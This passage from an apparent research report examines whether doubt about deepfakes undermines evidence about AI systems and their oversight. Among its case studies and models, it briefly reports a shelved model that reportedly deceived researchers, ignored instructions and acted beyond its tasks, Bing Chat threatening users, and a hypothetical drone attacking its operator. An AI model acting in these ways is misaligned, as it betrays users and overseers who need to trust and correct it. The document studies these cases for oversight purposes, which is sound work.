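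| Developer's own test report | Hard for an outsider, since readers can look for it on the developer's website | Mostly the developer, which holds the raw results |
| Outside evaluation | Hard, for the same reason | The evaluator, and anyone with access to the same version of the system |
| Leaked document | Easy, since a language model can imitate an internal memo | The developer, the person who leaked it, and reporters with a second source |

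In several of these cases, the party best able to check the evidence is also the one it embarrasses. A developer that calls a screenshot fake may be telling the truth and may have server logs to prove it, but outsiders can't tell whether the denial is true unless the developer shows them the logs.

Repeating the test does not always help, because a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time. If it gives dangerous advice once in every 1,000 attempts, an evaluator who asks the question 100 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing that advice, and might wrongly conclude that the original screenshot is fake.

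OECD's *Tesla Settles Fatal Autopilot Crash Lawsuit in California* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, describes a 2023 crash in which Tesla's driver-assistance software failed to detect a stationary emergency vehicle. The entry's summary is labeled as AI-generated. According to the entry, the settlement spared Tesla a jury trial and further public scrutiny, so no jury tested the evidence.

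### Three different objections

People who reject evidence about an AI system may be making any of three objections:

- **The record is forged.** The conversation or event never happened, or somebody altered the recording. Finding out where the file came from can often settle this.
- **The record is real, but the test was contrived.** The system did behave this way, but only because somebody arranged unusual conditions or hid the failed attempts. Settling this requires details of how the test was run and how often.
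- **The record is real, but somebody published it as marketing.** The publisher had something to sell, which is a reason to look for independent results but does not make the record false.

Only the first objection can be disbelief caused by synthetic media. The others would make sense even without deepfakes and are often reasonable.

### Tesla and the recordings of Elon Musk

Walter Huang, an Apple engineer, died in March 2018 when his Tesla Model X left its lane and hit a concrete barrier in Mountain View, California. He was using Autopilot, software that helps with steering, braking and speed but requires the driver to stay attentive. Fortune's *Tesla settles wrongful death lawsuit brought by family of Apple engineer* (2024) reports that he appeared to have been playing a video game on his phone. His family sued in 2019, arguing that Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, had repeatedly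 exaggerated what the technology could do.

The family wanted to show what Tesla had led buyers to expect by using recordings of Musk discussing Autopilot in interviews and talks. In August 2022 they asked Tesla to admit that he had made the statements. Tesla replied that the statements were irrelevant and that it could not verify outsiders' recordings without unreasonable burden or expense. It raised the possibility of deepfakes only after the family asked the court to compel an answer.

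In a filing of 20 April, Tesla (2023) argued that if people could fake whole interviews, they could also fake single words or phrases. It cited deepfakes of Musk already in circulation, including a supposed TED Talk about cryptocurrency, and websites found through a Google search that explained how to make more. Musk had received copies of the recordings and could not recall the details of what he had said. Yet the same filing repeats Tesla's formal answer that it "does not expect the file has been altered or manipulated".

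The judge, Evette Pennypacker, called Tesla's position "deeply troubling". Pennypacker objected that famous people could say whatever they liked in public and then "hide behind the potential for their recorded statements being a deep fake" (Nayak and O'Kane, 2023, *Elon Musk’s lawyers argue recordings of him touting Tesla Autopilot safety*). In a longer extract posted online by Willison, the court refused to set such a precedent. Pennypacker ordered Musk to answer questions under oath for up to three hours by video link, but only about whether he was the person in the recordings and had made the statements. The judge declined to punish Tesla, finding that it had made efforts to respond. At the hearing, Tesla's lawyer said that the company did not mean to suggest the videos were deepfakes and had raised the issue because "we're living in a world today where these things exist".

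Βλαχάκης ends the story with the order for Musk to testify, but Tesla changed its position within weeks. The court had also told the family to say where they had found the recordings. Until then they had supplied only the audio and video files and, according to Tesla, had refused several requests for the source. In May they gave Tesla the web addresses of all but one, so it could compare those files with the versions online. One of Tesla's lawyers said in a sworn statement, *Declaration of Lauren O. Miller in Support of Tesla, Inc.'s Motion*, that this would allow the company to admit the recordings were authentic. In June Tesla (2023) told the court that it had given the family its new answers, and argued that Musk's testimony was no longer necessary. The company settled the case in April 2024, the day before the trial was due to start, so no jury considered the recordings.

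This case fits the definition of the liar's dividend only loosely, although people often cite it as an example. Tesla pointed out that deepfakes exist and declined to confirm that the recordings weren't deepfakes, but it never said that any of them was fake. Its response resembles the general warning that Ternovski and colleagues tested more than the flat denials in Schiff and colleagues' experiments. If Tesla benefited, it was probably by delaying its answers and making more work for the family, rather than by making people doubt the recordings. Nine months passed between the family's first requests and Tesla's offer to answer them directly, and the family's lawyer called the exchange "very consuming". But the family could probably have shortened it by naming their sources sooner.

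The dispute was about what Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, had said, not how the car had behaved. In its filing, Tesla called the underlying facts of the crash clear. Doubts about the recordings of Musk did not affect the findings of federal investigators, who had already concluded that Huang's distraction and Autopilot's limitations probably caused the crash and had criticized the way the software monitored drivers' attention.

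### AI agents on Moltbook

Moltbook, a discussion forum for AI agents (programs that can act with little supervision), opened on 28 January 2026. Within days, its agents seemed to have founded a religion called Crustafarianism, declared humanity obsolete and started inventing a private language. Andrej Karpathy, a former director of AI at Tesla, shared a post that called for spaces where humans could not watch the bots. *MIT Technology Review* found that a human pretending to be a bot had written the post, according to Business Today (2026). Conversations about exterminating humanity also appeared to be largely fake, according to Fortune (2026).

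404 Media revealed that an exposed database let anyone take control of any agent on Moltbook and post as it. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) describes how Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute traced several viral screenshots to human marketing accounts or to posts that were not on the site. A missing post suggests that a screenshot was forged, but somebody could have deleted the original.

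Li tried to measure how much of the activity was autonomous. The software behind the agents activates them at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, so an agent should post at a fairly steady rate without human prompting. If a person tells it to post something right away, that breaks the rhythm. Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts by the average gap. An agent that posts every four hours on average, with a standard deviation of one hour, scores 0.25.

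Li treated scores below 0.5 as signs of autonomy and scores above 1 as signs of human influence. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% fell into the autonomous group, 54.8% into the human-influenced group, and the rest in between. Li also traced six viral episodes to the first agents that posted about them, and none started with a clearly autonomous agent.

An irregular posting rhythm cannot show what the human did. Someone may have dictated a manifesto word for word, or just told the agent to post more often. Other possible signs of human involvement, such as promotional wording, did not correlate with the timing. Li concludes that these signs and the timing capture separate kinds of influence, but the lack of correlation could also mean that timing is a poor measure.

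Better support comes from a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Irregular posters made up 87.7% of the agents that posted in the first six hours, compared with 36.9% overall. This suggests that people were watching those agents closely, though not necessarily writing their posts. *On Moltbook* (Schneier, 2026) quotes *MIT Technology Review* as calling even the posts that bots wrote "more puppetry than autonomy".

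People who took the staged posts for spontaneous AI behaviour were deceived. Doubt about a striking screenshot from Moltbook is now warranted, because anyone could have posted as any agent. It would be excessive to doubt a log from a well-documented test in the same way, and it is not known whether the episode led anyone to do so.

### The drone that "killed" its operator

In 2023 a false story about a military AI system spread without any forgery. The Royal Aeronautical Society published a report of its UK summit, where Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, had described what sounded like a simulated test. In Hamilton's account, an AI-controlled drone "killed" its operator. After it was trained not to do that, it destroyed the communication tower the operator was using.

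Screenshots of the report spread widely. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* quotes the correction that the society added on 2 June, in which Hamilton admitted he had misspoken. He said that the simulation was a hypothetical "thought experiment" from outside the military, and that the Air Force had never run such an experiment and would not need to run one to see that the outcome was plausible. According to PolitiFact, an Air Force spokesperson also denied that any such simulation had taken place.

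The screenshots and the report they came from were authentic. Checking the file could not have exposed the error, because the mistake was in what Hamilton had said. Hamilton and the Air Force, who issued the correction, both had an interest in ending the story, and outsiders cannot inspect every military simulation. But the original claim also came from Hamilton, so there was little reason to keep believing it after he retracted it.

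### Robots that looked computer-generated

On 3 December 2025 the Chinese company EngineAI released a video of its humanoid robot, the T800, breaking doors and performing spinning kicks. A notice in the video said it contained no AI-generated material, computer graphics or sped-up footage. Some viewers suspected computer graphics anyway, because the robot moved so quickly and fluidly. The next day the company published behind-the-scenes footage of the robot performing the movements (Thu Thao, 2025, *Chinese humanoid robot's martial-arts demo sparks skepticism*). This is probably the clearest recent example of people mistaking genuine footage of an AI product for synthetic media, although the proof came from the company itself.

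A few weeks earlier another Chinese company, UBTECH, had shown hundreds of humanoid robots marching into shipping containers. In *‘It is fake’*, Ngo (2025) reports that Brett Adcock, chief executive of the American robot maker Figure, said the robot at the front was real and everything behind it was fake. He cited the way ceiling lights reflected off the robots' heads. Shenzhen Government Online, the website of UBTECH's home city, presents the video in a report on mass production and delivery of the robots. Neither is neutral, since Adcock runs a competitor and the city has a local company to promote. If the footage is genuine, the person who stood to gain from calling it fake was a rival rather than someone it incriminated.

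In November 2025, people watching IRON, a humanoid robot made by the Chinese electric car maker XPeng, suspected that there was a person inside. Dao Insights' *Chinese company creates humanoid robot so lifelike* describes how XPeng's founder, He Xiaopeng, had assistants cut open the synthetic skin on the robot's leg on stage to expose the machinery. Some sceptics then suggested that the suit contained a person with a prosthetic leg. They were accusing XPeng of faking the demonstration rather than forging a video, and people could have made the same accusation before generative AI existed.

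Viewers may be reasonable to doubt robot videos, since both real and fake ones circulate. Snopes has debunked computer-generated clips that people passed off as the work of the robotics company Boston Dynamics, but it has also traced a viral video of dancing robots that turned out to be real. DW examined AI-generated videos of robot soldiers, one of which had a logo with missing characters and a jumble of keywords on the screen.

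### One video and all three objections

A Tesla video from October 2016 shows how the three objections can get mixed up. In it, a Model X drives from a house in Menlo Park to Tesla's headquarters in Palo Alto. The caption says the person in the driver's seat is there only for legal reasons. Musk tweeted that the car had driven with "no human input at all".

Nayak and O'Kane noted that lawyers in the Huang case might ask Musk to authenticate the video. There was little reason to suspect a forgery, because Tesla itself had published the video and kept it on its website.

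The objection that the demonstration was contrived was much stronger. KSL's *Tesla video promoting self-driving was staged, engineer testifies* reports testimony by Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's director of Autopilot software, that the car had followed a predetermined route using a three-dimensional map. He also said that drivers had taken control during test runs and that a test car had hit a fence while trying to park itself. *The New York Times* had reported the mapping and the crash in 2021, but from anonymous sources whose claims readers could not check, whereas Elluswamy was named and testified under oath.

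Tesla had also used the video as marketing. Elluswamy said it was meant to show what Tesla could build into the system rather than what customers could buy in 2016. A lawyer for Huang's family replied that showing it without a disclaimer was "obviously misleading". Both could be right, since a company can sincerely believe it can build a feature and still lead buyers to think they already have it.

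The word "fake" could refer to any of these objections. Someone who hears that Tesla's self-driving video was fake may conclude that the drive never happened, although according to testimony, a real car followed a route Tesla had prepared. They may then be too quick to dismiss other genuine recordings as forgeries. Proof that the file is authentic can mislead too, if people take it as proof that the car could reliably drive itself.

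How much viewers can learn from a genuine demonstration depends heavily on the attempts they don't see. If one car completes a route 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, the better car is nine times as likely to succeed on a single attempt announced in advance. But if each company can make 20 attempts and publish its best, the better car is almost certain to complete the route at least once, and the worse one still has an 88% chance. Viewers can then barely tell the cars apart from the published videos, even though the footage is real.

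The same problem affects other robot demonstrations. Jonathan Hurst, a co-founder of Agility Robotics, says in Ars Technica's *The skeptic’s guide to humanoid robots going viral on the Internet* that people who see a humanoid robot dance wrongly assume it can do whatever a human dancer can. He adds that many start-ups exploit this assumption to raise money.

Published examples of AI failures can also be unrepresentative. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice once in 1,000 attempts, someone who asks 3,000 times has a 95% chance of getting at least one dangerous answer, which they can screenshot and publish. The developer could fairly object that the screenshot makes a rare failure look common. That would not justify ignoring the problem, because if a million people each asked once, about 1,000 of them would get the dangerous advice.

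There are very few documented cases of people suggesting that a genuine record about an AI system was forged. Tesla's lawyers raised the possibility without asserting it, some viewers doubted EngineAI's video, and Adcock accused UBTECH of forgery. None of these three cases involved a genuine recording of an AI system failing. A clear case would need such a recording, someone who dismissed it as synthetic, and later proof that it was authentic.

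Some cases may remain hidden because real evidence was successfully dismissed. Companies may also have little need to claim forgery, since they can often say that a test was contrived. That objection may be partly true and is harder to disprove. A false claim of forgery is riskier because a web address or a second copy of the file may be enough to expose it.

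## What wider disbelief would do to the oversight of AI

No published study appears to have measured whether doubt about authentic material weakens the oversight of AI, which involves finding out how AI systems behave and correcting, restricting or withdrawing them. The closest, *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026), surveyed 960 people in the United States. It used scenarios to test how well people recognize the ways generative AI can fail and the harm that could follow, but did not test whether they would believe evidence that a failure had happened. Any estimate of the effect of disbelief must therefore rely on simple models and on comparisons with other fields in which people decide whether to act on a warning.

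### Who can check a report

An evaluator who doubts a report that a chatbot gave dangerous advice can ask the same chatbot the same question. If it gives dangerous advice every time, the evaluator's initial suspicion hardly matters.

An evaluator's prior doubt about a report of a failure matters more when the failure is rare, because a short test will probably miss it. If the reported failure happens once in 1,000 attempts, an evaluator who was 50% sure that the report was genuine should still be about 48% sure after 100 attempts without a failure, and about 5% sure after 3,000.

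Rerunning a test also requires the version of the system that failed, with the same settings and tools, and outsiders often need the developer's help to get it. In July 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, described what independent researchers should try to establish after an AI agent acts against people's intentions, and what access they might need.

Legislators, journalists and members of the public mostly cannot rerun tests of AI systems themselves. In September 2026 METR's president, Chris Painter, gave the US Senate written testimony about incidents involving AI agents. A senator who doubted it could demand documents or call another witness, but would still be relying on someone else's account. Generalized disbelief should therefore do more damage among these groups than among evaluators. Evaluators are still vulnerable, because they cannot test every claim and have to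 choose which ones to check.

### Choosing which reports to investigate

Suppose a team receives 200 reports of AI failures, of which 40 are genuine and the rest are forgeries, jokes or mistakes. At first the team accepts 80% of the genuine reports and 40% of the false ones as worth investigating. After a run of hoaxes, these rates fall to 60% and 20%.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine reports investigated | 32 | 24 |
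| False reports investigated | 64 | 32 |
| Share of investigations that find a real failure | 33% | 43% |

Like the viewer in the earlier example who grew wary of deepfakes, the team is more suspicious but no better at telling which failures are genuine. It misses eight more genuine failures and avoids 32 wasted investigations, so the change does harm overall only if a missed failure is more than four times as harmful as a wasted investigation. That might not be true when a chatbot gets a shop's opening hours wrong, but it certainly would be when one recommends a fatal dose of a medicine.

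The threshold of four again depends on how many of the reports are genuine. If only 10 of the 200 were, a missed failure would have to be more than 19 times as bad as a wasted investigation.

Extra doubt can help a team find more failures when it is short of time. Suppose the team can carry out only 56 investigations. Under the old standard it accepts 96 reports and, if it picks 56 of them at random, finds about 19 genuine failures. Under the new standard it accepts 56 reports, investigates them all, and finds 24.

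But a team with enough time for all 96 could easily misjudge the change. Its managers would see fewer wasted investigations and a success rate up from 33% to 43%. They wouldn't see the eight extra failures in the rejected pile unless those failures happened again, so they would have little reason to relax the standard.

Projects that collect reports of AI failures already have to decide which reports to believe. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) describes one that gathers them from public posts. Scorers must choose the lower score when in doubt, and before giving a high score they must consider whether "a sceptical AI safety researcher, seeing only this post" would find the incident genuine and worth noting. The researchers accept that some inauthentic reports may still get through. They compare their project to Britain's Yellow Card scheme, through which patients report their own reactions to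 medicines, because the collection as a whole is useful even though nobody can vouch for every report.

*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) describes a registry whose main dataset has 336 records. The registry lists any report that meets its rule on evidence, without confirming every claim, and it separates harm that happened from failures that were only shown to be possible. Listing a doubtful report keeps it on file, where it can become more credible if a similar one arrives later. The registry's researchers disclose that their employer sells security products for AI agents, which gives sceptics a reason for doubt unrelated to forgery.

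### Reports that must convince several people

The person who sees an AI system fail is rarely the person who can withdraw it. Suppose a report of the failure has to convince a support worker, an engineer, a safety manager and an executive, one after another. If each believes it with probability 0.9, all four believe it 66% of the time (0.9⁴). If disbelief lowers each probability to 0.75, all four believe it only 32% of the time, about half as often.

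Repeated reports of the same failure offer some protection against disbelief. The next table shows the chance that people believe at least one report, if they judge each one separately.

| Independent reports of one failure | Each person believes 90% | Each person believes 75% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 32% |
| 2 | 88% | 53% |
| 3 | 96% | 68% |
| 5 | 99.5% | 85% |

Even a fairly sceptical organization will therefore learn of common failures, but it may miss rare ones. Suppose people have 10 million conversations a month with a chatbot, and one in 20 of those who see a failure reports it. A failure that happens once in 100,000 conversations occurs about 100 times a month and produces about five reports, while one that happens once in 500,000 occurs about 20 times and produces about one. At the lower level of belief, there is an 85% chance that a report of the first failure reaches someone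 who can act on it that month, and a 32% chance for the second. The rarer failure may well be more dangerous, and it is also harder for an evaluator to reproduce.

Repeating a report stops helping if people doubt all reports of that kind. Suppose the person in charge at each of four stages has a one in four chance of dismissing every report of an AI failure as fake, and otherwise believes them all. On average people still believe 75% of reports, but sending five reports works no better than sending one, because whoever rejects the first also rejects the other four. The chance that at least one gets through stays at 32%. If only the executive might dismiss every report, and the other three people judge each report separately, the chance is 70%. A survey that measured only average belief would give the same result for these organizations.

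A chain of people also filters out false reports, which changes the case for scepticism. Suppose all 200 reports from the earlier example pass through four people, and each judges them as the team did.

| Reports that convince all four people | Each accepts 80% of genuine and 40% of false reports | Each accepts 60% of genuine and 20% of false reports |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine (out of 40) | about 16 | about 5 |
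| False (out of 160) | about 4 | fewer than 1 |

When one team makes the decision, extra doubt causes it to miss eight more genuine failures but avoid 32 wasted investigations. When four people must approve each report in turn, extra doubt causes them to miss about 11 more genuine failures and stop only about four more false reports, because they were already stopping nearly all of the false ones. An organization with many layers of approval therefore has little to gain from making everyone in it more sceptical.

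These models probably overstate the loss in a well-run organization, because people in a chain can learn from one another. If the first person believes a report with probability 0.75 and then checks it well enough that each of the others believes it with probability 0.95, the report gets through 64% of the time, close to the original 66%. A frustrated witness can also bypass the chain by going to a regulator or a reporter, who must also decide whether to believe the witness.

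### False alarms in weather and air traffic

Researchers have tested for a cry-wolf effect, in which false alarms make people ignore true warnings. Tornadoes provide a demanding test because about 75% of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms, according to *Cry Wolf Effect?*, a study of people in the country's south-east.

Earlier researchers had found little evidence of the effect. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared tornado casualties from 1986 onwards in parts of the country with different shares of false alarms. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports that they found strong evidence that people were more likely to be killed or injured where false alarms had recently been more common. Casualties are useful evidence because they reflect what people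 did rather than what they told an interviewer. However, places with many false alarms may differ in other ways, and a statistical model can only adjust for measured differences.

Trainor and colleagues (2015) found that people's impressions of how often warnings were false did not match the actual rate in their county, but the actual rate still predicted how they responded to warnings. If false alarms can affect behaviour without people noticing how common they are, asking people whether they trust warnings could miss the effect.

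*Cry Wolf Effect?* compared the answers of 4,162 participants in four surveys with the number of warnings and false alarms in their counties. Contrary to the earlier research, it found little support for the fear that false alarms make the public complacent. The surveys may have missed changes in behaviour that people don't notice in themselves, so the results don't disprove the evidence from casualties, but they make a large and universal cry-wolf effect less likely.

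Air traffic controllers seem to cope well with false alarms. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined radar data on 497 alerts that warned controllers of two aircraft getting too close. Of these, 47% were false. Controllers at sites with more false alerts were no more likely to miss a true one or to respond late, and aircraft at those sites did not get too close more often. Controllers often acted before the alert sounded.

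Controllers probably resist the cry-wolf effect because they can check the radar themselves. A family at home at night usually cannot see whether a tornado is coming. Similarly, an AI evaluator with access to the system can check it directly, while a newspaper reader usually cannot, which suggests that hoaxes would affect the reader more.

False alarms might also discredit other kinds of warning. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024), a study that recorded 315 conflict alerts in West African airspace over 11 months, suggests that controllers might start to disregard other alarms if false alerts are frequent and sound the same. This is close to generalized disbelief. The public could similarly start to disregard careful test reports about AI if they looked like forged screenshots.

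People who issue warnings can respond by being more selective. The Christian Science Monitor describes forecasters who missed more tornadoes and gave shorter notice, but may have saved lives by raising fewer false alarms. AI evaluators must also choose which failures to publicize. If they announce every weak result, the public may pay less attention to a strong one later.

These comparisons have limits. A false tornado warning is an honest mistake from a familiar source, while anyone can forge an AI incident, so people might respond by ignoring strangers and still trust established evaluators. But sheltering from a tornado usually takes little effort, while withdrawing an AI product can cost a company a fortune, which gives the company a much stronger motive to accept any reason for doubt.

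### A cancelled model and a redacted report

In two episodes from the autumn of 2026, people acted on evidence about AI systems, or at least accepted it. In the first, OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to launch it in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October (CNA, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*). In internal tests, the model reportedly ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and did things beyond its assigned tasks (*Wall Street Journal* report, summarized in Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

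OpenAI's researchers found the problems, and the people who could stop the release believed them. This is the best outcome the chain model allows, but the circumstances favoured it. OpenAI had run the tests itself, so nobody had to wonder whether an outsider had forged the results. The public could also believe the announcement fairly easily, because a company has little obvious reason to invent a failure that delays its own product. We can learn little from one success about how often companies act on such evidence, because outsiders might never hear about a developer that dismissed its researchers' findings and released its model anyway.

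In the second episode, outsiders had to judge a finding without seeing most of the evidence. The AI company Anthropic gave METR access to internal data and staff so that METR could estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR concluded that the capabilities of Anthropic's models were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

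METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Their agreement allowed METR to disclose the redactions and say whether its findings depended on them. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and warned that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

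Several close observers of AI accepted the finding anyway. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from the public version that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the project or see the unredacted report. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) noted that the report had persuaded many readers to expect faster progress, but would have preferred fewer redactions and wanted Congress to obtain the full version. Mowshowitz also pointed out that someone looking only at publicly released models could still argue that the pace had hardly changed. The redactions therefore hid evidence that outsiders could not easily replace.

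Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), an Associated Press story, summarized the finding as development "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago" and left out the range. A reader who later learned that the true figure might be 1.3 could feel misled by the original report, even though it described its uncertainty carefully.

These reactions are evidence against the idea that people now disbelieve anything they cannot check. But most of the readers who accepted the finding knew METR's work, and one was a colleague. Nobody appears to have tested how ordinary readers respond to a redacted evaluation, or whether they trust it less than a complete one.

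Anyone who wanted to reject METR's conclusion could also have done so without mentioning deepfakes, by pointing out that the evidence was secret. That would have been true, and it is easier than saying that a record is forged, that a test was contrived or that the publisher is selling something, because it accuses no one. This doubt is partly reasonable, since readers could not tell how they would have interpreted the missing data.

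Secrecy can limit oversight even when everyone believes the first reports. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) describes how Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes became aggressive and threatened users after Microsoft announced it in February 2023. Microsoft never published a report on what had happened. Even people who believed the users' accounts would have learned little from the company about the cause. At present, lack of access probably limits outside oversight of AI more than disbelief does.

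### Who has to prove what

Disbelief does not always benefit the developer. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A reader who distrusts every document about AI would discount the reassurance as well as the warning.

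The result then depends on who carries the burden of proof. Suppose a regulator needs to be 70% sure before acting. An honest test report would normally leave it 80% sure of the report's conclusion, but general doubt about such reports reduces this to 55%. If the law lets companies sell a product until someone shows it is dangerous, this doubt weakens oversight, because a dangerous product stays on sale. If companies must first show that a product is safe, the doubt makes oversight stricter but less accurate, because a safe product stays off the market.

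*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* argues that policymakers who fixate on existing evidence will systematically neglect some problems, partly because companies disclose selectively. Wider disbelief would worsen this neglect where the law requires proof of danger, because officials would accept less of the evidence that companies and evaluators do publish.

### Public concern about AI

Polls show Americans worrying more about AI, the opposite of what might be expected if they were already dismissing evidence about its dangers. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys with randomly recruited samples and found that negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five. In a Pew Research Center survey in June 2026, 52% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI and 9% were more excited than concerned, a ratio of more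 than five to one, up from about two to one in 2021. In a Quinnipiac University poll in September 2026, 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In an AP-NORC poll, 64% said AI is developing too fast (Scripps News, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026).

In Pew's survey, similar shares of Democrats (56%) and Republicans (49%) were more concerned than excited about AI. People tend to doubt news that suits the other side's politics, so genuine evidence of an AI failure may meet less partisan resistance than a recording of a politician, at least while the parties agree this closely.

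However, none of these polls asked people to judge a piece of evidence. Someone can worry about AI in general and still dismiss a particular screenshot as a forgery. Fear of deepfakes may be one reason people are concerned, so concern and disbelief could rise together. Worried people may also be too quick to believe bad news about AI, as some were when they mistook staged posts on Moltbook for the agents' own ideas.

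The American figures are a poor guide to other countries. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that Gallup found more adults with positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of 37 countries. Most people in those countries might welcome a reason to doubt a report of an AI failure, while many worried Americans would easily believe the same report.

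## Tests of ways to restore belief in genuine evidence

A remedy for generalized disbelief has to make people more willing to believe authentic material, not just quicker to reject fakes.

The simplest candidate is a credit saying who took a picture. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025), in *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, showed 2,870 British adults a real article about protests in California, illustrated with either a press photograph or a closely matched AI image. Afterwards, 47.2% of those who saw the photograph without a credit said it was AI-generated, compared with 42.9% of those who saw it with one. With roughly 700 people in each group, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten. Almost the same share (45.8%) said the unlabelled AI image was AI-generated, so most people were probably guessing. The question did not let them say they were unsure.

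A credit is also weak evidence because anyone can type one. A cryptographic signature is much harder to copy.

### How a signed provenance record works

The main standard for provenance records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which grew out of projects at Adobe, the BBC and Microsoft. Its basic unit, as Darapaneni and colleagues explain, is the manifest, a set of signed statements about where a file came from, how people edited it and whether AI was involved. A news photograph's record could build up as follows:

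1. The camera computes a hash of the image, a short string that changes if anyone alters the image. It puts the hash in a manifest, along with details such as the time and the device, and signs the manifest with a secret key. An attached certificate identifies the key's owner. Leica released the first consumer camera with this feature in October 2023.
2. An editor crops the picture in a program that supports the standard. The program adds a manifest that describes the crop, refers back to the camera's manifest, and has its own hash and signature.
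3. The newspaper adds its signature when it publishes the picture.
4. A reader's software computes the hash again. If it matches the signed one, nobody has changed the picture since the last signature. The software also checks who signed. IPTC's *Origin Verify verification tool*, from a standards body for the news industry, looks for the signer's certificate on a list of verified publishers.

*Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) points out that a valid record can document how a file was made but cannot verify that the event it shows occurred. An actor could impersonate a politician in front of a signing camera, or someone could point the camera at a screen showing a deepfake. Tesla's 2016 self-driving video could have had a valid record, since a real car did drive the route.

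A missing record does not show that a file is fake. Signing is optional, and Darapaneni and colleagues note that screenshots, re-encoding and most uploads remove the record.

Provenance records may also be less secure than they appear. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) report the first comprehensive independent security analysis of C2PA. They conclude that the current specifications fail to meet their own security goals, and that nobody should yet rely on them for journalism or legal evidence. The earlier model of political recordings assumed that nobody could forge a provenance record. If forgers can, a record should raise belief less, and a forged record could make a fake more convincing than it would be with no record.

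### Whether people believe signed pictures more

In *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions* (2023), Feng, Ritchie and colleagues asked 595 people in the United States and Britain to rate nine posts in a mock Twitter feed, then rate them again with provenance records attached. Participants rated trust on a scale from 1 to 5. They could open a picture's record by clicking an icon on it. About half of them saw only intact records. The others saw some marked "incomplete", which can happen when someone edits a picture in a program that does not support the standard, and some marked "invalid", which indicates tampering.

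| Record | Change in trust, true claims | Change in trust, false claims |
|---|---|---|
| Intact, in a feed where all were intact | +0.05 (could be chance) | −0.24 |
| Intact, in a feed where some were faulty | +0.19 | −0.15 |
| Incomplete | −0.53 | −0.66 |
| Invalid | −1.14 | −0.68 |

Intact records did little to raise trust in honest posts, but faulty records lowered it substantially. The rows cover different posts, and everyone rated each post twice, so some of the smaller changes may only reflect people rating a post again. The effect of faulty records is more certain because different people saw the same genuine news post with different records. Marking one article's record incomplete lowered trust by 0.48 points compared with an intact record, and marking another's invalid lowered it by 1.13.

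Some participants thought a problem with a picture's credentials meant there was a problem with the picture itself. One suggested replacing "incomplete credentials" with a harsher phrase, such as "unreliable source". Three of the five researchers worked for Adobe or the BBC, which support the standard, so they had little reason to exaggerate this problem.

A larger experiment, reported in *C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in News Platforms Across Western Countries*, had a much better result. In late 2024, Trattner, Forstner and colleagues showed article previews with real photographs to 6,114 people in the United States, Britain and Norway. They compared three versions of the label with no label, using seven-point scales.

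| Label under the photograph | Gain in credibility of the images | Gain in trust in the outlet |
|---|---|---|
| Logo only | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| Source, date, place and a note on edits | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| Full details, including how the outlet verified the image | 0.77 | 0.50 |

The two experiments' results may differ because Trattner and colleagues printed the details under each photograph, whereas Feng and colleagues put them behind an icon. In the newer experiment, a logo without the details also had little effect. The sources may matter too, since the articles came from established outlets, such as the BBC and CBS News, while most of Feng and colleagues' posts came from invented accounts.

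This is the strongest evidence that a provenance record can make people believe genuine photographs more. But Trattner and colleagues tested no fakes, so they cannot tell whether people judged the pictures better or would trust any picture with a detailed caption. They also made up some details when the real ones were unavailable, and participants could not have noticed. A forger could do the same in an ordinary caption, so the signature matters, but the experiment did not test whether readers would check it.

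In a BBC trial, 83% of participants said that seeing provenance records made them trust the media more. This figure is often cited, but the BBC's *Does provenance build trust?* describes the 1,200 participants as self-selecting. The BBC's other quantitative research found a mainly neutral effect, with some gain among people who did not use the BBC.

### Genuine pictures without a record

Signing could make people more likely to believe signed pictures but less likely to believe authentic unsigned ones. To test this, researchers would have to show one group a genuine unsigned photograph among other unsigned ones and another group the same photograph among signed ones, which none of these experiments did.

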